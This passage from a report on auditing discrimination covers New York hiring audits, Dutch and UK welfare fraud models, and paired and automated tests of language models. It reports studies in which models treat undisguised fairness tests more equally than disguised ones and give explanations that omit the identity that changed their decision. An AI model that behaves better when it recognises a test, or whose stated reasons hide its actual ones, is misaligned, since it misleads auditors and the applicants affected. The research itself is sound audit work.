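The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to this group and were rejected, and the upper limit that they all belong to it and were selected. Suppose a tool selects 90 of 200 Black applicants, a rate of 45%, while the most-selected group's rate is 50%. The impact ratio is 0.90. With 100 more applicants of unknown race, the ratio could be as low as 0.60 or as high as 1.27.

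Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below the usual threshold of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a large share.

The law also leaves out age and disability, and requires no comparison of error rates. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave many other decisions to the auditor, including how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

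### Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2018, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to score welfare recipients for the risk of fraud. The city told the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The journalists did the test themselves, after a request to the city gave them enough information to run the model on anonymised data about residents (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025).

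This was far more access than the readers of a New York audit get. The journalists could change one characteristic of a person, keep the others the same and see how the score changed. They found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise it. Because nothing else had changed, the difference had to come from the model. The experiment could not show how many people the city had investigated without good reason. By the time the findings appeared in March 2023, Rotterdam had stopped using the model, after criticism from its own auditors.

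### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes when it built Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and reject a higher share of those it investigated. The model's 15 inputs did not include sex, nationality or ethnic background. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what happened to the project.

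The city gave the journalists its code and documents when they asked, but data protection law prevented it from sharing records about individuals. So the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for each group, which required some trust. The city could not exactly reproduce all of its earlier figures, though the results were substantively the same.

Smart Check learned from past investigations, so it could have learned the caseworkers' prejudices. The city tried the first version on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants, and had experts re-examine the applications it flagged. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differed on every measure, but not always in the same direction.

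| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last measure, Dutch applicants fared worse, because a larger share of the Dutch people the model flagged had done nothing to warrant an investigation. The city chose the second measure, reasoning that needless investigations should fall evenly on each group. By that standard, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

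To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that caseworkers had considered worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the opposite. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion in the data. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In the official Dutch algorithm register, Amsterdam said the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

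The city then used the corrected model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original problem. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city shelved the model in November 2023.

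Lighthouse Reports attributes part of the failure to a cut-off that was probably too low for real applicants. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers ordinarily flagged about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of mistakes. The reversal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants is harder to explain. The earlier test poorly predicted how the model would treat the next group of applicants, even though the city had access to everything it needed.

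### The UK's model for benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. If the model scores a request as high risk, a member of staff reviews it without knowing that the model referred it. The department has full access to the model and does its own audits.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group and how often those referrals were correct. It counts a referral as correct if the reviewer refused the advance. The table shows each group's rate divided by the comparison group's rate. The comparison group is people aged 35 to 44 for age and UK nationals for nationality.

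| Group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

DWP treats a higher referral rate as a good sign when the referrals are also more likely to be correct, because the model is then finding more fraud. That defence works for the two youngest groups but not for people aged 55 to 65. The table also has a consequence that DWP does not spell out. If a group's referral rate is $k$ times the comparison group's, its share of correct referrals is $q$ times as high, and the comparison group's share of correct referrals is $c$, then its rate of wrong referrals is

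$$k \cdot \frac{1-qc}{1-c}$$

times as high. When $q$ is below 1, this is always more than $k$. A legitimate or illegitimate request from someone aged 55 to 65 was therefore more than 2.8 times as likely to end in a wrong referral as one from someone aged 35 to 44. If half of the comparison group's referrals were correct, the figure would be about 4. For non-UK nationals it would be about 2.3, even though their referrals were correct almost as often as those of UK nationals.

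DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination, but decided to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It pointed out that a person makes every final decision and that legitimate claimants the model referred waited a median of one extra day. These facts are relevant to the size of the harm but do not explain the disparities. The audit covered only one legally protected characteristic, age. Too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional questions about the others, and the law does not list nationality by itself as a protected characteristic.

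In August 2026, the IMA, the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its own inquiry into the model and nationality without further action (*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

### The law in December 2026

Few laws now in force require as much as New York's. Illinois prohibits discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and, since January 2026, has required employers to give notice when they use it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Colorado passed a broader act in 2024, with yearly assessments of high-risk systems for discrimination, but has since replaced it.

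The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, treats software for hiring and for public benefits as high-risk. Developers will have to examine their training data for possible biases and register their systems. For most such uses, they may assess their own compliance without an outside auditor. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

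US federal agencies are retreating from disparate-impact enforcement, but the Justice Department opinion described in the first section does not bind the courts, and private plaintiffs are still bringing disparate-impact claims. The most important case for auditors is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its hiring tools. In July 2024 the court let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent" (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). In May 2025 it provisionally allowed people with age claims to sue as a group. The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the dispute is about the tools' effects (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's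 AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent much larger classes of applicants. Workday opposed this in November, and a hearing is set for 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments, several of which concern evidence that an audit would need. Workday contends that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the company's data contained no ages, and that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people who joined the age claim. It adds that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

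That last comparison is weak evidence in either direction. Applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's system in 2024 and received about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. Most applicants would therefore report rejection or silence whether the features had no effect or a substantial one. A useful comparison would need selection rates by group for similar jobs at both sets of employers. The court has not yet ruled on these arguments.

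### Reassurance or correction

Critics use the term "audit washing" for audits that make a system look fair without making it fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit by that firm with a failing result. A vendor announced that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening features, although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

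DWP similarly began by telling Parliament that its analysis raised no "immediate concerns" without publishing the figures, which the legal charity Public Law Project objects to in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. The charity obtained the analysis under freedom of information rules, and it showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

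The same history supports the reply that disclosure can lead to change. DWP promised to publish its analyses after criticism from a parliamentary committee, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. The 2025 figures are detailed enough for outsiders to dispute the department's reading of them, and DWP announced the retraining alongside them. Amsterdam spent years developing a system, then abandoned it because the city's own tests went badly. Even New York's weakly enforced law led some employers to stop using hiring tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

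Withdrawing a tool does not necessarily make decisions fairer. A New York employer that stops using its software can go back to human screening, which Local Law 144 does not require anyone to audit. Amsterdam's own comparison had found that caseworkers without the model wrongly investigated women more often than men.

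## Experiments with paired inputs

A paired test uses two applications that differ only in a signal of a protected attribute. This lets auditors separate the software's effect from differences between the applicants, which they cannot do with hiring records.

### From employers to language models

Economists developed the method, which they call a correspondence experiment, to study human employers. In the best-known example, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with names common among White Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, as Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026).

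Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters again found a gap in favour of White names in their experiment with 83,000 applications, mentioned earlier. Gao and colleagues report a gap of 1.6 percentage points after adjusting for employer and occupation. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, cite 2.1 points. The adjustment probably explains the difference between the two figures.

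Researchers now run the same experiment on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. An employer can ask one to read an application and recommend whether to interview the applicant, without training it on past hiring decisions. These models are easier to test than human employers, who would notice two identical résumés. Experimenters testing employers therefore have to vary the résumés and compare averages over many employers. A model can judge two versions of the same application in separate sessions, so the auditor sees both decisions.

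### The steps of a paired test

The auditor first needs base profiles, which can be real or invented. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district through a public records request, and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. Real applications resemble what a model would read in practice, but they contain stray clues, such as a mention of a husband, that could contradict the new identity. The researchers had to find and remove these clues. Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing profiles to suit about 6,000 advertised entry-level jobs.

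Gaebler and colleagues signaled race and sex through the name, title and pronouns in each application. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. They drew each name at random from a list of twenty for that group. With only one name per group, an auditor couldn't tell an effect of race from an effect of that name. The researchers then asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, and the answers usually matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Without such a check, equal treatment could just mean that the models hadn't recognized the applicants' race or sex.

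When Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the real applicants from 1 to 5, it gave Black and Hispanic applicants a 5 more often than White applicants, but gave White applicants at least a 4 more often. The estimates of these differences were imprecise, and the differences could have come from the applicants' qualifications. In the paired versions, qualifications were identical, so they could not explain a difference in ratings. Most of the eight models tested on these versions gave moderately higher ratings to women and to minority applicants.

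For yes-or-no decisions, the arithmetic is simple. Let $n$ be the number of pairs, $b$ the number in which only the White-named applicant gets a callback, and $c$ the number in which only the Black-named applicant does. Pairs with two callbacks or none add equally to both groups' rates, so they cancel out, and the gap in percentage points is

$$\Delta = 100 \times \frac{b-c}{n}.$$

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the gap. It uses only the discordant pairs, the ones that got different decisions:

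$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

Gao and colleagues gave each model 24,024 pairs. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the White-named applicant got a callback in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap is 510 ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If the model had no preference, each of the 1,396 discordant pairs would be like a coin toss. Each group would win about 698 of them, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 40. The formula gives

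$$\chi^2 = \frac{(510-1)^2}{1396} \approx 186,$$

while chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. Four pairs shared each job advert and so were not fully independent, but the conclusion held when the researchers treated each advert as a single observation.

McNemar's test detects only a net preference, so it can miss the effect of names when changes in opposite directions cancel out. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b changed its decision in 2,803 pairs, or 12% of the total. These changes split almost evenly, 1,382 to 1,421, so the gap was close to zero even though an individual applicant could still lose a callback because of a name.

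Some of those changes may have nothing to do with names, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice, even with random sampling switched off. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite earlier work in which six medical models changed their answers in 2.5% to 23.7% of exact repeats. They recommend measuring this "noise floor" before treating changed decisions as bias.

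### Different models, different directions

Of the 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested, only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured White names. Nine of the other 13 significantly favoured Black names, and seven still did after correction for the number of tests. A positive gap in the table means that the model favoured White names.

| Model | Callback rate | Gap (points) | Only White-named called back | Only Black-named called back |
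|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 543 | 792 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 |

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women. Most of these gaps would easily pass the four-fifths rule; for example, GPT-3.5-turbo's impact ratio for race is about 0.98. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which called back about 28% of women and 22% of men, an impact ratio of 0.79.

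Gao and colleagues interpret the pattern as a reversal between generations of models. However, they tested only one older model, and Gaebler and colleagues found that a later version of GPT-3.5 rated women and minority applicants higher. The difference could come from the version or the task, so the year of release can't be the only factor.

The evidence is better on how later models came to favour Black and female applicants. Developers first train a language model to predict ordinary text, then train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably, a stage often called alignment. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after this stage, using profiles that stated the candidate's race, sex and any disability. Alignment made the advantages of women and Black candidates about five times as large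 and more than doubled the disadvantage of disabled candidates. Across all the aligned models in the study, women were 13% more likely to be chosen than otherwise identical men, Black candidates were 8% more likely than otherwise identical White candidates, and disabled candidates were 6% less likely than non-disabled ones.

Those multiples exaggerate the change a little, because the models barely responded to qualifications before alignment either. Alignment also more than tripled the weight they put on qualifications, so part of its effect was to make the models capable of the task. Still, the effects of race and sex grew by more than the effect of any qualification. An auditor who tested only race and sex would miss the result for disability and could conclude that a model favours disadvantaged groups in general.

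### What realistic prompts bring out

Many early tests gave the model little more than a résumé, a short description of the task and a warning against bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed that models treat groups almost equally under such conditions. They then kept the warnings in the prompt and added details that a real employer might include: the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

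With Meta's details added, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps disappeared when the researchers told the three models to reason before deciding, but came back when they also told the models to interview only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers had to use an older Claude model for that last test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

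Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting the language praising diversity from Meta's careers page, which had seemed a likely cause, left the gaps about as large.

In other models, the wording of a job advert can change which group benefits. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language led some models to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit led to penalties against them. An employer therefore learns little from testing the model alone. The auditor needs to test it with the prompt the employer actually uses, including the job descriptions and selection rules.

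### Explanations that leave out the reason

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an auditor who reads it may still miss bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations from tests with significant gaps and found no mention of race or gender. They looked most closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity, and found no explanation that gave that identity as a factor.

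Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found similar omissions in pairs generated by software. In one pair, a single sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan. In its explanations, the model treated the same debt as an overwhelming problem when it refused the loan and as acceptable given the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved the loan. Overall, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion.

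In tests of one race-related signal, Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the signal in 67.5% of ordinary responses and GPT-4.1 in 6%. Grok's responses sometimes counted diversity in an applicant's favour and sometimes dismissed the applicant's background as irrelevant, so an auditor would still need paired inputs to find out whether the decision depended on the signal.

Asking models for reasons is also an unreliable way to make their decisions fairer. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had 18 models compare résumés, with and without asking them for a short explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups was 0.072 with explanations and 0.065 without. Some models became fairer when asked to explain, and others became less fair.

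### How the question changes the answer

Audits of language models often contradict one another, even when they test the same model. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) suspected that the form of the question was partly responsible. Lukk wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, varied the names to signal race and sex, and gave the appeals to 14 models. The models favoured minority claimants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when they ranked several appeals side by side.

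The type of decision may also matter. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 1% to 3%. GPT-4o-mini was one of these models, but it favoured women by 1.85 points in the callback test by Gao and colleagues.

The salary test complicates this contrast because it changed more than names. Male versions might describe the candidate as "decisive" and female versions as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues separated the effects of these descriptions from those of names, titles and pronouns in a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models. Each model played both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert, which gave eight combinations. The masculine descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight, but a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four.

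Forcing a model to choose can also produce a large disparity. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine models compare résumés that differed in clues to ethnic background. When the instructions forbade ties, the models tended to pick whichever résumé came first, and the selection-rate ratio against Anglo candidates was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. When the instructions allowed ties, seven of the models declared a tie at least 94% of the time.

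Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, but it might reflect a preference too weak to appear when ties are possible. That preference would matter to an employer who uses the model to choose between equal candidates, but the ratio greatly exaggerates its effect on ordinary screening.

### A large test that found no gap

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage (sorting patients by urgency). They sent 40,726 requests to five models. For each field, they combined 12 base profiles with 40 names and asked the models to rate an application, accept or reject it, or rank four applications.

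Before collecting the data, they chose their main test, which was whether the difference between Black and White job applicants would reverse between rating and ranking. They found no evidence that it did, and none of their 36 planned group comparisons remained significant after correction. On Lukk's original appeals, the same five models gave results in the same directions as Lukk's, but these were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, so part of the reversal may also depend on forced ordering.

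A null result is useful only if the test could have detected a real disparity. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the triage rankings and measured them with the same analysis.

| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

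The analysis detected the two larger planted disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. Lukk's largest racial effect on rankings was only 0.067 positions, and these results do not establish that the test could detect an effect that small. Vohra and Ravikiran collected enough additional hiring data to rule out a penalty of that size against Black job applicants, but such a penalty remains possible in lending and triage.

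Being listed first had a detectable effect, improving an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions on average. In standardised units, this effect was 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest difference between groups. The comparison is too uncertain to establish that order matters more than race or sex, but an auditor who always listed one group first could easily mistake the effect of order for discrimination.

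Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. In a side test with reworded instructions, applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower. The researchers then found that their schedule had assigned weaker applications to the Black names. When they compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. Auditors have to balance names and profiles in every subset of the data they analyse, not just in the experiment as a whole.

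### When a model recognises the test

A model might behave better when two applications differ only in a name, because the comparison looks like a test of discrimination. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among several appeals. When only the names differed, the models overwhelmingly split the money equally, and the average racial disparity was $36. When Lukk disguised the test by also varying the stories, in a balanced pattern that still isolated the effect of names, the disparity rose to $121.

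To test directly whether models recognized the comparisons as fairness tests, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a separate session and asked what the request was for. Given a list of options, the models identified every undisguised comparison as a fairness test. They also chose that option for 70% of disguised comparisons, but this is not evidence that they saw through the disguise, because they chose it for 74% of placebo comparisons, in which all the names came from the same group. When the models answered in their own words, without a list to give them the idea, they described 89% of undisguised comparisons and only 2% of disguised ones as tests of fairness or bias.

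Recognition may not explain the equal treatment. The five models gave tied ranks to all the otherwise identical applications, including those that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. A tie is the sensible ranking for such applications, whatever purpose the model infers for the request. Undisguised comparisons are therefore a poor guide to real hiring, where applicants are never identical and a small preference can decide between them.

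### How a null result and a small gap can both be right

Gao and colleagues found significant racial gaps in most recent models, but Vohra and Ravikiran found none. The studies have only one model in common, Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues tested it on 24,024 pairs and measured a gap of 1.04 points in favour of Black names. Vohra and Ravikiran asked it for yes-or-no hiring decisions on 120 applications with Black names and 120 with White names. In a sample of that size, a one-point gap would be a difference of about one decision.

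Combining the five models made the second study sensitive enough to reliably detect an average gap of about half a percentage point. However, an average can hide a gap in one model. If Qwen favoured Black names by one point and the other four models showed no gap, the average gap would be only 0.2 points.

Sample size is not the whole explanation, though. If all five models had gaps of a full point in the same direction, Vohra and Ravikiran would almost certainly have detected them. The other four models may have smaller gaps. The newest OpenAI model that Gao and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4-mini, also had no significant gap. The prompts also differed. Gao and colleagues told the model to act as a hiring manager and named the company and job, while Vohra and Ravikiran gave minimal instructions. Karvonen and Marks's experiments suggest that such details can matter.

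When the five models rated job applications from 1 to 5, Black-named applicants scored 0.047 points higher on average. Most of the recent gaps in the callback test were in the same direction, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction. Recent models probably have small racial gaps or none when they judge short profiles with little detail. These results are weak evidence of how the models behave when given a particular employer's instructions.

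Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on fictional patients in pain. None of 1,386 comparisons between patients of different race or sex showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. But a smaller study in the same paper could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions to prescribe strong opioids. The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. The same White male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

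### What a name signals

Keita and colleagues point out that a name can suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race. A gap in results between two sets of names could therefore partly reflect social class. Some groups are also hard to signal. Keita and colleagues combined names with memberships and, for some groups, languages, then asked four models to identify the candidate's background. The models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates at least 98.5% of the time, but Native American candidates only 48% of the time. The figure for White candidates was 8%, mostly because the models answered that they could not tell.

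Conclusions about a model's bias can depend on how the prompts signal a person's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels. According to Young and Matthews, across 14.8 million prompts these signals changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways, and the size and direction of the apparent bias depended on the signal. A test that uses only names may therefore not show how the same model treats someone whose dialect reveals their background.

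### What remains after the name is gone

Employers sometimes remove names from applications to prevent discrimination. Tan and colleagues examined the information that remains, using 4,000 nameless résumés that differed in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with groups in Singapore. The models identified ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from languages, and inferred sex from hobbies and activities.

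Deleting the languages too may not be enough to hide an applicant's background. Chen and Xiao gave every résumé the same language line and varied only the descriptions of community work and interests. The models still identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. They always succeeded when the clues were explicit, but with faint clues the success rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model.

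A model that can infer a person's group may not act on it. In the Singapore study, résumés with clues that the candidate was a Chinese or Caucasian man tended to rank highest, and those with clues that the candidate was a Malay or Indian woman tended to rank lowest. Chen and Xiao used résumés for jobs in Sydney and found that minority and Anglo candidates' suitability scores differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. The two studies used different models, clues and jobs, so each result could be right in its own setting.

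Removing names and pronouns from the real teaching applications had little effect on the differences in selection rates between groups. Gaebler and colleagues also found that a simple statistical model could still predict race and sex from the redacted text quite accurately.

### Proxies that the test holds fixed

Gaebler and colleagues point out that a system that deletes every name before judging an application would pass any paired test that swaps names, even if it still disadvantaged a group through the rest of the application. Likewise, changing an applicant's recorded group has no effect on the loan model in the first section, because the postcode that causes the gap stays the same in both versions.

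An auditor can avoid this problem by changing the proxy itself. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over candidates linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college also signals prestige and location, so this alone did not prove that race was responsible. But the researchers had white-box access to some of the models, and the gap shrank greatly when they suppressed the internal patterns that represented race in a separate set of examples.

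A test can show that a model responds to a proxy without showing whether the response is justified. Membership of a robotics club may suggest that an applicant is male, but it may also suggest useful technical experience, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. To decide whether the response is justified, an employer would need evidence about how well club members do the job. The auditor also has to think of a proxy before testing it, and an ordinary résumé contains far more possible proxies and combinations of them than anyone could swap by hand.

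## Automated search for inputs that expose discrimination

A paired test covers only the pairs that an auditor thinks to write. Software can create and check thousands of pairs a minute, and since 2017 researchers have built programs that search for pairs whose two members a model treats unequally. Most of this work concerns models that read a table of inputs, such as age, income and occupation, rather than text.

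### What the search looks for

Write an input as $(p, n)$, where $p$ stands for the protected attributes and $n$ for everything else. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, define what this report calls a discriminatory pair as two valid inputs for which

$$p \neq p' \quad \text{and} \quad f(p,n) \neq f(p',n),$$

where $f$ is the model's decision. One such pair is enough to prove that the decision depends on a protected attribute. It doesn't show how many people the model affects, or whether the dependence is justified.

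A tester can easily check a single input by trying every other value of the protected attribute and seeing whether the decision changes, but there can be too many possible inputs to check them all. The eight datasets used in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 quadrillion different inputs. At a million checks a second, checking all 4.13 quadrillion would take about 130 years.

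Discriminatory pairs can also be rare. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 600 points, and being a man adds 10 points. Sex then changes the decision only for people whose other inputs earn them 590 to 599 points. Many methods therefore search near the model's decision boundary, where a small change to an input reverses the decision.

### From random sampling to a two-phase search

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou introduced the first of these programs, Themis, in 2017. It picks random values for all the inputs and then varies the protected attribute. One advantage of random sampling is that the share of sampled inputs that fail estimates the share in the whole input space. But it easily misses rare failures. If none of 1,000 random inputs fails, the true share could still be about 0.3%, which is about 28,000 inputs even for the smallest of Du and Chen's datasets.

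Udeshi and colleagues made the search more efficient with Aequitas, which uses the tendency of failures to lie close together. In the lender example, a woman with 594 points belongs to a discriminatory pair, and she probably still would if her income changed slightly. Aequitas first samples inputs at random to find some failures, called seeds, and then searches near each seed.

Most later methods have kept these two phases, according to Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*. A simple version, with the search limits from their experiments, looks like this:

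```
function in_pair(x):
    for each other value v of the protected attribute:
        y = copy of x with the protected attribute set to v
        if model(y) ≠ model(x): return true
    return false

found = empty set
seeds = empty set

# Global phase: look across the whole input space
repeat 1,000 times:
    x = new input
    if in_pair(x): add x to seeds and to found

# Local phase: look near each seed
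for each s in seeds:
    repeat 1,000 times:
        x = copy of s with small changes to unprotected inputs
        if in_pair(x): add x to found

return found
```

The methods differ mainly in how they choose the new inputs in the global phase and the small changes in the local phase.

### Using the model to guide the search

*Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues, 2019) adapted symbolic execution, a technique for testing ordinary software. Such software contains conditions like "if savings are below 1,000". The tester records the conditions that one input met, reverses one of them, and uses a constraint solver to find an input that fits the new list. The new input takes a different route through the program, so the tester wastes less time on inputs that the program handles the same way.

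A trained model usually has no readable conditions, so the researchers used LIME, a tool that approximates a model's behaviour near a given input, to build a small decision tree that imitates the model there. Once they found a discriminatory pair, they reversed only conditions in the tree that seemed to matter little, so that the next input would probably reveal discrimination too.

The researchers compared the symbolic method with Themis on 12 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with up to 1,000 tests for each. They first removed the duplicate tests that Themis generated. On average, 30.3% of the symbolic method's tests exposed discrimination, compared with 6.4% of Themis's. On the fraud data, however, Themis found three failures and the symbolic method found none.

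Constraint solvers are slow on large neural networks. ADF, by Zhang and colleagues, avoids them by using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. In the global phase, ADF follows the gradients towards the decision boundary. In the local phase, it favours changes that barely affect the output, so that an input that exposes discrimination still does so after the change. EIDIG speeds up the search by reusing part of each step's direction in the next and calculating gradients less often. NeuronFair uses only the gradients of neurons that it identifies as biased. All three need white-box access, which few outside auditors have.

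ExpGA needs only the probabilities that a model predicts. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm*, choose as seeds the inputs for which an explanation tool ranks the protected attribute as important. They then give each input $x$ a fitness score,

$$\text{fit}(x) = |P(x') - P(x'')|,$$

where $x'$ and $x''$ are copies of $x$ with two different values of the protected attribute and $P$ is the predicted probability of a given decision. Inputs with high scores are more likely to survive to the next round. The survivors swap some of their values with one another, a few values change at random, and the process repeats. This genetic step matters a great deal: when the researchers replaced it with random exploration from the same seeds, no more than 6% of the tests exposed discrimination, compared with an average of about 49% for the full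 method.

### Keeping the inputs realistic

A program that looks only for changed decisions can test applicants who could not exist. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a model that grants a loan to a 10-year-old. If two 10-year-old borrowers differed only in the protected attribute and got different decisions, that would still prove that the model uses the attribute, but it would be a poor guide to what happens to real applicants.

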